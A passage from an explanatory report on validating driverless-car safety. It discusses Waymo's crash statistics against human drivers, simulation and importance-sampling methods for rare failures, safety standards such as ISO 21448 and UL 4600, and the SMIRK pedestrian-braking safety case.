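The main assumption, that each kind of surprise keeps occurring at the same rate, fails when the fleet moves to a new city. If the first city has no trams, the estimate of 0.03 doesn't include them. Drivers, road markings and weather differ too. The developer has to start a new log but can keep the old fixes.

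A new season can have a similar effect. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night collects 10,000 hours in just over four days. If those days are in June, the log contains no driving on Halloween or in snow. Surprises also come in clusters. One flood or street festival can affect dozens of cars, so 400 logged events may contain much less information than 400 independent ones.

### 271 million driverless miles

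Waymo has by far the largest published record of driverless miles. The latest figures on its safety website cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The Los Angeles Times gave the total as 170 million in its spring 2026 report on the flood recall.

Waymo counts the crashes it has to report to NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. It compares them with human drivers' police-reported crashes in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to human crash rates in the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

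| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals come from applying the Poisson model to Waymo's counts, and these intervals account for chance but not for errors in the human rates.

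Waymo's employees did the analysis and have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. Outsiders can check the crash counts against the federal reports, but the mileage comes from the company.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, analyzed 977 crashes and other incidents involving Level 4 vehicles from several companies between July 2021 and December 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). The researchers read the written description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total. They excluded about a quarter of the incidents, for example because a person was driving, and judged 22% of the rest to be possibly reportable.

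Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its mileage. They found that Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, based on 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026). With so few crashes, the reduction could range from roughly 59% to 75% when accounting for chance alone. Judgements about what people would report add further uncertainty. The result is still good evidence, because a different team using a different method also found a large reduction.

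The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small. Waymo's own figures for Austin, which cover many more miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes. An authority in a new city can't assume the average will apply there.

Deaths are still too rare to compare. At RAND's rate, human drivers would cause three deaths in 271 million miles, almost exactly the distance needed for a test with no deaths. But Waymo's miles don't amount to such a test, because they come from many software versions and exclude freeways, while RAND's rate covers all American roads. Waymo's figures also combine deaths with serious injuries. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal data up to the end of 2024.

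Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a separate comparison of deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that this was still true after the September 2026 update. Waymo points instead to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because these crashes were already known, the simulations provide little evidence about unknown hazards.

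### What a good average hides

A low crash rate is also evidence about unknown hazards, because the count includes injuries from every cause. With three serious crashes in 271 million miles, the upper end of the 95% interval is about 3.2 per 100 million miles, compared with about 21 for human drivers. If unknown hazards often caused serious injuries in these five cities, the rate would be higher.

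The average doesn't show what caused the remaining crashes. Even if 60 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes came from mistakes that a sober, attentive person would never make, the total would still be 82% below the human rate, because the cars would have avoided so many ordinary crashes caused by drink, speed and distraction. The reduction was 96% for injury crashes at junctions but only 48% for rear-end ones, and in many of those the Waymo car may have been the one in front.

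The average excludes dangerous behaviour that injures no one, such as illegally passing a school bus. Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data on human drivers exclude them too. For example, if a stopped Waymo causes two other cars to collide, that crash isn't counted. Streets blocked by waiting cars aren't counted either, although Waymo does count crashes in which somebody hits one of its stopped cars.

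Koopman, the safety engineer, broadens this criticism, arguing that such dashboards can serve as public relations and play down edge cases, traffic jams and minor incidents, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Waymo partly accepts the point, saying that its statistics aren't meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable and are used only to check the safety case after the cars are on the road.

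Infobae also reports that critics object to the human benchmark because it includes old cars and distracted drivers. They say the comparison mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo replies that emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end collisions, which are only a quarter of all crashes, while its own cars reduce many types of crash. Waymo also had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models in a study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which answers the objection about old cars fairly well. Waymo admits that it can't make a similar comparison with sober drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

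Some of Waymo's cars are empty, so fewer people can be hurt, but this can't explain most of its reduction in injury crashes. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepts that these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but considers the federal data inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues also call their method of reading every description unsustainable as the number of incidents grows.

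Waymo answers doubts about rare hazards by arguing that its crash rate could not be so low if its cars failed in many of the difficult situations that people meet in a lifetime of driving. An average American drives about 850,000 miles in a lifetime, according to Infobae, so Waymo's record covers about 319 lifetimes. A situation that a typical driver meets once in a lifetime would have come up about 319 times. If the car usually caused a serious crash in that situation, the record would include far more than three serious crashes.

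The argument is much weaker for rarer situations. Suppose only one driver in 1,000 ever meets a particular hazard, so that it occurs once per 850 million miles. Waymo's cars would then have a 73% chance of never having met it. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so if driverless cars did all that driving, they would meet the hazard about 3,500 times a year.

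## Can simulation replace rare encounters?

A fleet may drive for years without meeting a particular hazard, but a developer with a good simulator can create it thousands of times in a day and repeat the same tests for every new software release. However, somebody has to choose which hazards to simulate, and the results are useful only if the simulated car fails where the real one would.

### A pedestrian behind a van

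Scenario-based testing puts a vehicle through representative and dangerous traffic situations instead of relying only on total mileage, as *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) explains. Engineers describe these situations at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". A logical scenario turns the words into parameters, each with a range. A concrete scenario takes one value from each range, which is enough for a single run.

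| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 20–50 km/h | 45 km/h |
| Distance to the pedestrian when she comes into view | 5–40 m | 18 m |
| Speed of the pedestrian | 0.4–3 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| Gap between the van and the car's path | 0.5–2 m | 1 m |

With the reaction time and braking assumed for the ladder, the car needs 19.3 metres to stop from 45 km/h, so in this run it hits the pedestrian at about 14 km/h. At 40 km/h it would have stopped 2 metres short of her.

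Testing every combination of ten values for each of these four parameters takes 10,000 runs. With ten parameters it takes 10 billion, so developers have to choose which combinations to run. DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), a document from the French transport ministry, proposes that the manufacturer identify the most severe scenarios in each family. If the car handles those, it should also handle the milder ones.

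This works for the speed of the car, since a faster car is harder to stop, but not for the speed of the pedestrian. In the run above, the car reaches her line after 1.9 seconds. By then, a pedestrian moving at 2 metres per second would already have crossed the car's 2-metre-wide path, and one moving at 0.4 metres per second would not yet have entered it. The dangerous speed is in the middle of the range, so a tester who tried only the extremes would miss the collision.

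### Where scenarios come from

Crash records are an obvious source of scenarios to simulate. NHTSA published about 50 functional scenarios in 2018, based on the situations that typically precede American crashes. But these records describe the mistakes of human drivers, and driverless cars make different ones. It's hard to imagine crash records leading anyone to test whether a car drives off because its software classifies it as blocking a school bus.

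Fleet logs contain the situations that driverless cars have encountered, but developers can easily overlook an object that perception missed. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, therefore recommend combining data with the knowledge of experts, who can anticipate problems that no one has recorded.

In September 2024, DGITM asked officials and engineers to invent scenarios at a one-day seminar. Their lists included scenarios that the existing lists lacked. In one entry, a child hidden by other vehicles runs after a ball. Since a single day's work extended the lists, the new ones are probably incomplete too.

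Software can also combine elements, such as every type of road with every type of road user and manoeuvre. This produces many scenes that nobody has recorded or imagined, but only from elements that somebody has entered, so no scene will contain a ladder unless somebody enters one. DGITM acknowledges that such methods can't verify that developers have included every reasonably foreseeable scenario, or that the car responds safely to those they have included. It adds that responding safely to every scenario on an official list wouldn't prove that the car is safe either.

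Testers need some way to decide when they have run enough scenarios. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes several measures of coverage. Dispersion is the radius of the largest region without a test:

max over x of [ min over i of d(x, x_i) ],

where x is any point in the range, x_i are the tested points and d is the distance between two points. If a tester runs the van scenario at 20, 30 and 50 km/h, the largest gap is centred on 40 km/h, and the dispersion is 10 km/h. Star discrepancy compares each region's share of the tests with its share of the whole space. If 60% of the runs are in a tenth of the space, that region has a discrepancy of 0.5.

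Both figures measure how evenly the tests fill the space the engineers described. A developer could cover the van scenario almost perfectly and still have no test with a ladder. An even spread also does not reflect how often each situation occurs. The survey's other option is to keep testing until the estimated probability of failure is below a limit, which requires choosing runs differently.

### 100 million runs for one estimate

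The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is the Monte Carlo method. The tester draws N runs at random, so that each situation appears as often as it would on the road, and counts the failures:

P̂ = (number of failures) / N.

If the true probability is P, the standard deviation of this estimate is √(P(1 − P)/N). For a small P, the error relative to P itself is therefore about

1 / √(N · P).

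To estimate the failure rate with a relative error of 10%, the tester needs to observe about 100 failures. If the car fails in one run in a million, that takes about 100 million runs.

At ten seconds each, these runs add up to 32 years of driving. A large company could afford to run a thousand computers at real-time speed, which would finish in 12 days. For a failure that occurs in one run in a billion, the same computers would need 32 years.

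In *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, slides from NASA's Ames research centre, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) call the direct method inefficient and inaccurate for rare failures. If failures average one per million runs, a tester who stops after one million runs has a 37% chance of seeing none, and would then estimate the probability as zero.

### Making rare events common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous situations more often than they really occur and then correcting for this. Let p(x) be the probability of a run x on the road and q(x) its probability in the test. The estimate becomes

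P̂ = (1/N) · Σ I(x_i) · p(x_i) / q(x_i),

where I is 1 if the run ends in a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The fraction p/q is the weight of the run.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out without looking in one van scene in 10,000, and the car hits one in 100 of these pedestrians. The overall probability of a collision is one in a million. The tester makes the pedestrian careless in half of all runs, so each run with a careless pedestrian has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 20,000 runs there are about 100 collisions, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, which is again one in a million. The relative error is still about 10%, but the test needs 5,000 times fewer runs.

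The method works only if q is above zero for every situation in which the car could fail. If the tester never simulates a pedestrian who turns back halfway, the estimate leaves out all collisions with such pedestrians, and more runs won't add them. The values of p also have to be right. If the tester assumes that one pedestrian in 10,000 is careless but the real figure is one in 2,000, the true risk is five times the estimate, and the simulation wouldn't reveal the mistake.

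Choosing q well is difficult. The ideal q would produce only failures, each in proportion to its real frequency, but constructing it requires knowing the probability the tester wants to estimate. With a poor q, a few failures can have enormous weights, and the estimate then depends on whether the test happens to include one of them.

### Searching for the most likely failure

A developer who wants to improve a car can often start by looking for failures, which is easier than estimating the probability of failure. Stanford AI Lab distinguishes estimating that probability from finding any failure, known as falsification, and from finding the most likely failure.

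Adaptive stress testing does the last of these. According to *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020), it uses reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error to increase a reward. The software controls the car's surroundings. At each step it receives a reward of log p(x_t | s_t), where x_t is what the surroundings do next and s_t is the present state, and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the runs that end in a failure, the most likely one has the highest total reward.

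For example, the car might hit a pedestrian who hesitates in the road, a situation that occurs in one scene in 1,000. It might also hit a pedestrian who runs on ice in low sun. If running, ice and low sun are independent and each occurs in one scene in 100, all three occur together in one scene in a million. In base-10 logarithms, the totals are −3 for the first case and −6 for the second, so the software learns to produce the hesitating pedestrian, which has the higher total.

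This gives the engineers a sensible first problem to fix. But such searches tend to settle on a single failure, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). The software might return the hesitating pedestrian a thousand times at slightly different speeds and never reveal that the car also misses cyclists at night.

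### Traffic trained to cause crashes

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) combined reinforcement learning with importance sampling in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the simulated vehicles around the tested car. Every tenth of a second, each of these vehicles can change lane to either side or choose one of 31 accelerations. Most of the time, they drive like the traffic in recorded data. At selected moments, a selected vehicle makes a dangerous move with a probability learned by a neural network, and the importance-sampling weights correct for the extra danger.

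In a preliminary experiment, a network earned 20 points for each crash it caused. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because nearly all the training data came from moments when no crash was possible. The "dense" version discards these moments and links the remaining ones together. It discarded 99.3% of the steps, and the network then learned to cause crashes.

The table gives the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence.

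| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the short motorway, the car crashed about once in 6.3 million runs in ordinary traffic and once in 310 runs in trained traffic. After weighting, the types and severity of the crashes agreed with those from 234 million ordinary runs. This is strong evidence that the method is accurate for the simulated traffic.

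The figures for the real car need more caution. The ordinary ones must be calculations, since nobody could drive a car round a track 25 million times. The 156 runs may also, by chance, include no failure with a very large weight, which would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

The other vehicles on the test tracks were also virtual. They existed only in a traffic simulator, so the car's cameras and lidar couldn't detect them. The tests therefore assessed how the car drove but not how it perceived traffic. Feng and colleagues varied mainly the road layout and the movements of other vehicles. They suggest using more recorded data to add weather and other conditions. This is reasonable for rain, but it would be harder to do for ladders because few recordings contain one.

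### The curse of rarity

A year later, Liu and Feng, two members of the same team, generalised the problem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024). They argue that learning and testing are difficult because dangerous events are rare and take a very large number of variables to describe. In their view, it doesn't matter much whether these events follow a heavy-tailed distribution (they say "long tail").

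Their theorem concerns the training of a neural network. Each training example suggests a small change to the network, and the software averages the suggestions from a batch of examples. Suppose that the harmless examples cancel out on average and only the dangerous ones carry useful information. Using all the examples and using only the dangerous ones then give the same average change, but the first has a variance at least 10^r times as large, where

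r = −log₁₀(probability of a dangerous event).

If one example in a million is dangerous, r is 6 and the variance is at least a million times as large. If each batch had 1,000 examples, 999 out of 1,000 batches would contain no dangerous event, so nearly every change would be noise. The problem gets worse as the car improves, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous events to learn from.

The proof assumes that the size of the suggested changes does not depend on whether an example is dangerous. Liu and Feng say this assumption holds roughly at the start of training and is not strictly necessary. They add that in perception, common examples can outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods of rebalancing training data usually handle ratios of less than a thousand to one.

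They propose training on more data from rare situations, using models that generalise and reason better, and preventing dangerous situations through more defensive driving or roadside sensors. Their dense learning method is an example of the first approach.

Liu and Feng are right that rarity alone explains why random tests are so slow. But Koopman's point about the heavy tail still holds for a developer who wants to fix dangerous events, since the work depends on how many kinds there are. The theorem also assumes that someone can separate dangerous examples from harmless ones, which Liu and Feng admit is not trivial. This may be impossible for a hazard nobody has identified.

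### Simulating what the sensors measure

Many simulators give the planner an exact list of the objects around the car. That is enough to test braking and lane changes, but such a simulator could not have reproduced the Tempe crash, in which the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian. To test perception, a simulator has to generate camera images and lidar echoes realistic enough that the software makes the same mistakes as it does on the road.

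Log replay avoids part of the problem by running new software on sensor data from a real drive. The data are realistic until the new software drives differently from the recorded car. If the recorded car kept its speed but the new software brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the simulated car is 12 metres behind the recorded position after two seconds, and no camera recorded the view from there at that moment.

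Engineers can also add an object to a recording. To put a ladder on the motorway, they have to draw its shadow, cover the road behind it and change the lidar echoes. At 110 metres, with the beam spacing assumed earlier, an 8-centimetre ladder rail may return no echo, so adding a neat row of echoes would make the test too easy.

Neural reconstruction builds a three-dimensional model of the street from a recording, so that software can generate the view from a new position. One common technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a very large number of small, soft-edged blobs. Waymo (2026) says these reconstructions break down visually when the new route differs too much from the recorded one. Waymo was promoting an alternative, but the claim is sound, because a recording contains no data about the far side of a van that the car never passed.

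The alternative is a generative world model, which produces new scenes instead of reconstructing old ones. Waymo announced its World Model in February 2026. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to generate lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's route, the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

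Long scenes are harder to simulate because quality tends to get worse as a simulation continues. Waymo has a more efficient version of its world model for these scenes. Other companies have also built world models for driving, including the British developer Wayve (GAIA) and NVIDIA (Cosmos).

### Do simulated failures match real ones?

A developer can check a simulator by staging the same runs on a test track and in simulation. Suppose the real car and the simulated car each miss a low obstacle in 10 of 200 runs. The failure rates match, but if only four of the failures occur in the same runs, the simulator has failed to reproduce six real failures and has produced six that didn't happen on the track. The developer therefore has to compare individual runs, and for perception individual frames, as well as totals.

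There is little public evidence comparing failures in generated worlds with failures on the road. Feng and colleagues compared one simulation with another, and Waymo's announcement contains no comparison with real failures. European law requires manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible, but outsiders can rarely see the results.

The recalls offer some indirect evidence. Waymo says its software drives billions of miles in simulation, yet the August 2025 release that made cars pass stopped school buses still reached most of the fleet. Perhaps no simulation included the right kind of stop, or the simulated buses drove off too soon. The failure proves that a familiar hazard can go undetected even after an enormous number of simulated miles, though it doesn't prove that the simulator was unrealistic.

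For the strangest scenes, even a careful developer has no real recordings to compare the simulation with. Waymo, for example, presumably has few lidar recordings of elephants. Still water can reflect laser pulses away from the car, so a simulated flood that returns clean echoes from its surface would test the car on the wrong lidar data. Waymo says its converted dashcam videos are the most realistic simulations because they come from real footage. That is fair for the images, but an ordinary video contains no lidar measurements, so the model has to generate all the echoes.

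Waymo could partly check the model by having it generate lidar data from the camera images alone for recorded drives, then comparing the result with the real lidar data. This would measure the model's accuracy on ordinary streets, but the errors might be much larger for a rare object such as an elephant.

### An elephant without a probability

Suppose the car makes a dangerous mistake in 30 of 1,000 generated scenes with an elephant. If the scenes are realistic and representative, it fails in 3% of encounters. To turn this into a risk per mile, the developer also has to know how often cars meet elephants.

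The model can't supply that number, because how often it generates an elephant depends on the prompts and its training videos, not on how often elephants appear on the roads of Phoenix. Without a known p(x), the importance-sampling weight can't be calculated. This is the main difference from Feng and colleagues' method, which assigns a probability to every move but covers only traffic that somebody has described. A generative model can add details that nobody requested, and one of them might expose a hazard missing from every list. But somebody then has to judge whether the scene could happen, as with one of Waymo's own examples, a snow-covered tropical street lined with palm trees.

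Developers reply that they don't need to know how likely such scenes are to benefit from them. A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics that the model "allows us to explore situations that were never directly observed by our fleet". Developers can want a car to stop for a lion without knowing how often lions appear on the road. If a car avoids an elephant, a longhorn and a car-sized tumbleweed without having trained on any of them, it can probably avoid other large objects that are new to it.

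This is a good argument for using generated scenes to improve a car, but a weaker one for using them to approve one, partly because large animals are easier to detect than a ladder lying flat. Waymo also describes the model both as a way to prepare its software and as a "more rigorous safety benchmark". The same scene can't be used for both, so a developer would have to keep some kinds of scene entirely out of training and reserve them for tests.

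Simulation is most convincing when it repeats known tests on new software. A developer could have tested the August 2025 release on a thousand simulated school buses before a car running it met a real one. That test doesn't require an estimate of how common school buses are, but the simulated bus has to stay stopped long enough for the software to classify it as blocking the way.

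## How is safety argued when some hazards are unknown?

Simulating a stopped school bus a thousand times doesn't show whether a developer's list of test situations is complete. Road testing leaves the same doubt. A Bayesian method can reduce the driving required, but only if engineers already have high confidence in the car, such as 90%. Safety standards describe how to build that confidence. Developers search systematically for weaknesses, then argue in writing, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

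### Four areas

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, divides scenarios into four areas, depending on whether the developers know about a scenario and whether the vehicle behaves dangerously in it.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian crosses in daylight, and the car stops | A ladder lies in the lane, and the developers know that the lidar can miss it at 110 metres |
| Unknown | An object that nobody listed lies in the lane, and the car avoids it | New software drives past stopped school buses, and nobody has noticed yet |

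Developers try to get as many scenarios as possible into the known, harmless area. They deal with a known hazard by changing the system or restricting its operational design domain (ODD). They have to find an unknown hazard before they can do either, so they look for it with road tests, simulation and analysis.

The analysis follows a chain of causes. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* gives the example of a new kind of road sign that orders drivers to stop. The network can't recognise the sign reliably because it has never trained on similar ones, and this weakness is called a functional insufficiency. The sign is the triggering condition, the wrong label is the faulty output, and driving on is the hazardous behaviour. If the network mistakes the new sign for an ordinary stop sign, the label is still wrong, but the car stops and no hazardous behaviour follows.

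Engineers can search along this chain in both directions. They can start with a weakness, such as radar software that gives less weight to echoes from stationary objects, and ask which objects would expose it, or start with a circumstance, such as low sun, and work out its effect on each sensor.

Suppose this search produces 400 hazardous scenarios. The developer eliminates 380 by changing the software and judges the other 20 rare or mild enough to accept. Road tests then reveal 12 unlisted scenarios, which the developer also fixes. The unknown hazardous area is now 12 scenarios smaller, but nobody knows whether it originally contained 15 or 15,000. The best evidence of its size is how often testers still find new kinds of hazardous scenarios. The area can also grow, as it did when Waymo's August 2025 release changed how cars behaved around school buses.

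ISO 21448 requires developers to validate that the residual risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. After release, they have to monitor vehicles in the field to check their estimate of that risk and find new risks.

### What counts as acceptable

The standard doesn't provide a number for acceptable risk. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, list four principles that developers can use to set one:

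- The new system is, overall, at least as good as the one it replaces (known by its French abbreviation, GAMAB).
- Its benefits to safety outweigh any new risks it introduces (positive risk balance).
- The developer has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable (ALARP).
- The system does not add noticeably to the risk of death that people face anyway (minimum endogenous mortality).

These principles can lead to different decisions about the same car. A robotaxi that kills 20% fewer people than human drivers satisfies the first two but may fail the third if a cheap extra sensor would save more lives. A car can also have a positive risk balance while changing who gets hurt, for example if it prevents many deaths among drunk drivers but causes a few among pedestrians.

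Developers also have to judge how severe a hazard is, which triggering conditions are reasonably foreseeable and when they have tested enough. Describing the ODD involves judgement too. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* describes determining every relevant property of the world as practically impossible, so the description has to remain coarse. ISO 21448 makes these decisions visible and puts them in order, but two competent teams could still follow it and reach different conclusions.

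### What the newer documents add

| Document | Edition | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Hazards from a system that works as built |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Requirements, data and monitoring for machine learning |
| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025 | Design and testing of a complete ADS at Levels 3 and 4 |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | A safety case with indicators that test its claims |

ISO/PAS 8800 applies when an AI model contributes to the risk of a safety-critical function. Nolte and colleagues explain that, under this specification, a model counts as AI if human knowledge doesn't completely define how the model produces its output. This includes a perception network but not a hand-written braking rule.

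Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive safety requirements for the model and link each one to requirements for the data. If the car has to detect any solid object more than 8 centimetres high, the dataset needs enough low objects at the right distances, and annotators must label any planks. Developers can also trace a gap in the data back to the safety requirement it affects. They keep monitoring the model after release, and any modified version needs approval again before it goes back on the road.

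ISO/TS 5083 covers the whole vehicle, with guidance on safe design, verification and validation for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, and on cybersecurity where it affects safety. A developer can use it to connect the work on faults, insufficiencies and machine learning, which the other documents treat separately. ISO/TS 5083 is a technical specification and ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, and both types have a lower status than a full international standard.

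UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case has to address, rather than prescribing particular road tests or a maximum crash rate. It also requires safety performance indicators, each of which is a measurement with a threshold that tests one claim in the safety case.

For example, a company might claim that its cars illegally pass no more than one stopped school bus in 10,000. If the fleet meets 3,000 such buses a week, the company should expect at most 0.3 illegal passes a week. Three or more in one week would happen by chance only about once in 280 weeks, so that would be strong evidence that the claim is false. The company would then have to correct the car or the argument, even if nobody had been hurt. The fleet's total mileage is useful, but alone it doesn't test a claim like this.

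An indicator works only if someone can detect the failure. To count the chains that the software misses, for example, the company needs another source of data, such as a collision sensor. The company can also set an indicator for unknown hazards, such as a limit of one new kind of surprise per 1,000 hours of testing. Exceeding that limit could show that its list of known hazards is less complete than the company assumed in its safety case, though it wouldn't identify the next hazard.

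### SMIRK, a safety case anyone can read

Companies rarely publish a full safety case for perception software. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. Researchers and Swedish engineering firms developed it together and released the software, the evidence and about 185 gigabytes of data.

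SMIRK assists a human driver on a country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Radar detects an object and calculates the time to collision. If that time is under four seconds, a neural network called YOLOv5 checks the camera image for a pedestrian.

The top claim is that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements within this ODD. Borg and colleagues divided it with AMLAS, a method from the University of York that prescribes 34 pieces of documentation and evidence. The main sub-claims are:

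- The requirements for the component correctly express what the whole system needs.
- The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate enough.
- The developers chose and trained the model appropriately.
- The model meets the requirements on data that played no part in its development.
- The component still meets them when it runs inside the complete system.

The system must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" led the team to require that the system identify pedestrians, missing them in no more than 7% of images within 50 metres. The "only if" led them to require that it also reject objects unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. The component may make no more than one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres.

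Twenty further requirements cover the data. For example, the images must show pedestrians from 10 to 100 metres away, from every angle and at every speed up to 15 km/h. The team placed each of eight human figures in 616 scenarios, using three figures for training and two for the developers' own tests. The other three (a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker) appeared only in the final verification.

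### The monitor and the construction worker

In the verification, the network missed a pedestrian in only 165 of 92,592 images within 50 metres, or 0.18%. But it made 330 false detections in 158,066 images within 80 metres, about twice as many as allowed. Roughly half of these were pyramids it mistook for people.

SMIRK therefore also has a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, similar to the novelty detectors described earlier. An autoencoder compresses the part of the image with the supposed pedestrian into 1,024 numbers and then tries to reconstruct that part from them. It has learned to do this for the training images, so a large error suggests that the object is unfamiliar. If the mean squared error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK does not brake and leaves the decision to the driver.

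The monitor rejected every pyramid and cube, and false detections fell from 330 to 23. But misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927, or 3.2% of images, which is still below the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements.

Their separate results for men, women and children are less reassuring. The construction worker was the only man in the verification data, and he accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses. Each pedestrian appears in roughly 30,900 images within 50 metres, so SMIRK missed the worker in about 8% of his images. SMIRK still meets the 7% limit because it applies to all pedestrians together. But SMIRK must also identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance, and the monitor apparently ignored this man because he looked unfamiliar.

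Borg and colleagues focus on the child, whom they call the most troublesome case, and show that SMIRK meets the limits for him. He was harder to detect at long range, but within 50 metres SMIRK missed him in only 0.8% of images.

Ignoring unfamiliar objects makes some sense for SMIRK. A driver can brake for a pedestrian the system has missed, but has almost no chance to counteract sudden braking for a cone. A driverless car has nobody to correct a miss, so the same monitor should slow the car when it detects an unfamiliar object.

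The team also tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions appeared. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead, which left too little room. In 13 further scenarios with simple shapes, SMIRK never braked for the shapes. It did well in the four scenarios with the construction worker, but four successes are weak evidence about a problem that affects 8% of images.

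Borg and colleagues admit many gaps. The simulator contains only what somebody adds to it, so the network learned what is *not* a pedestrian from empty roads and a few cylinders. The simulator's catalogue has no girls or female construction workers, and every pedestrian has the same radar signature. The monitor is unreliable within 10 metres, where SMIRK switches it off. The requirements cover only upright people, not someone lying in the road, like the woman the Cruise robotaxi dragged. The team has not systematically analysed how the argument would change for a real car.

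### From missed frames to harm per hour

A miss rate per image is not yet a risk. To estimate how often a driverless car would injure someone, a developer could use

injuries per hour = encounters per hour × P(miss lasts too long) × P(nobody else prevents the collision) × P(injury in a collision).

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the car's path once in 1,000 hours, nobody else can prevent a collision, and half of all collisions cause an injury. Suppose also that the car hits the pedestrian only if it misses them in ten consecutive frames, or one second at SMIRK's frame rate. With a miss rate of 3.2%, and if misses in different frames are independent, the probability of ten in a row is

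0.032¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁵,

and the car would injure someone about once in 200 trillion years. If it instead misses 3.2% of pedestrians in every frame and sees the rest perfectly, the rate is 0.001 × 0.032 × 0.5, or one injury in 62,500 hours. The miss rate per frame is the same in both cases.

SMIRK's misses were far from independent. With the monitor switched on, it missed pedestrians in 1.9% of images within 80 metres. If the misses were independent, about 0.34% of five-frame sequences would contain two or more, but 2.3% did, nearly seven times as many. The counts would fit roughly 260 runs of about 11 missed frames, each run lasting just over a second. Once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK treats it as unfamiliar for the rest of the encounter, so a single wrong rejection can cause a run of misses.

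This makes the step from frames to encounters the weakest part of the calculation for ordinary pedestrians. Developers can strengthen it by counting misses per encounter instead of per image. For rare objects, the number of encounters per hour may be just as uncertain, and there is no estimate of it for a hazard that nobody has listed.

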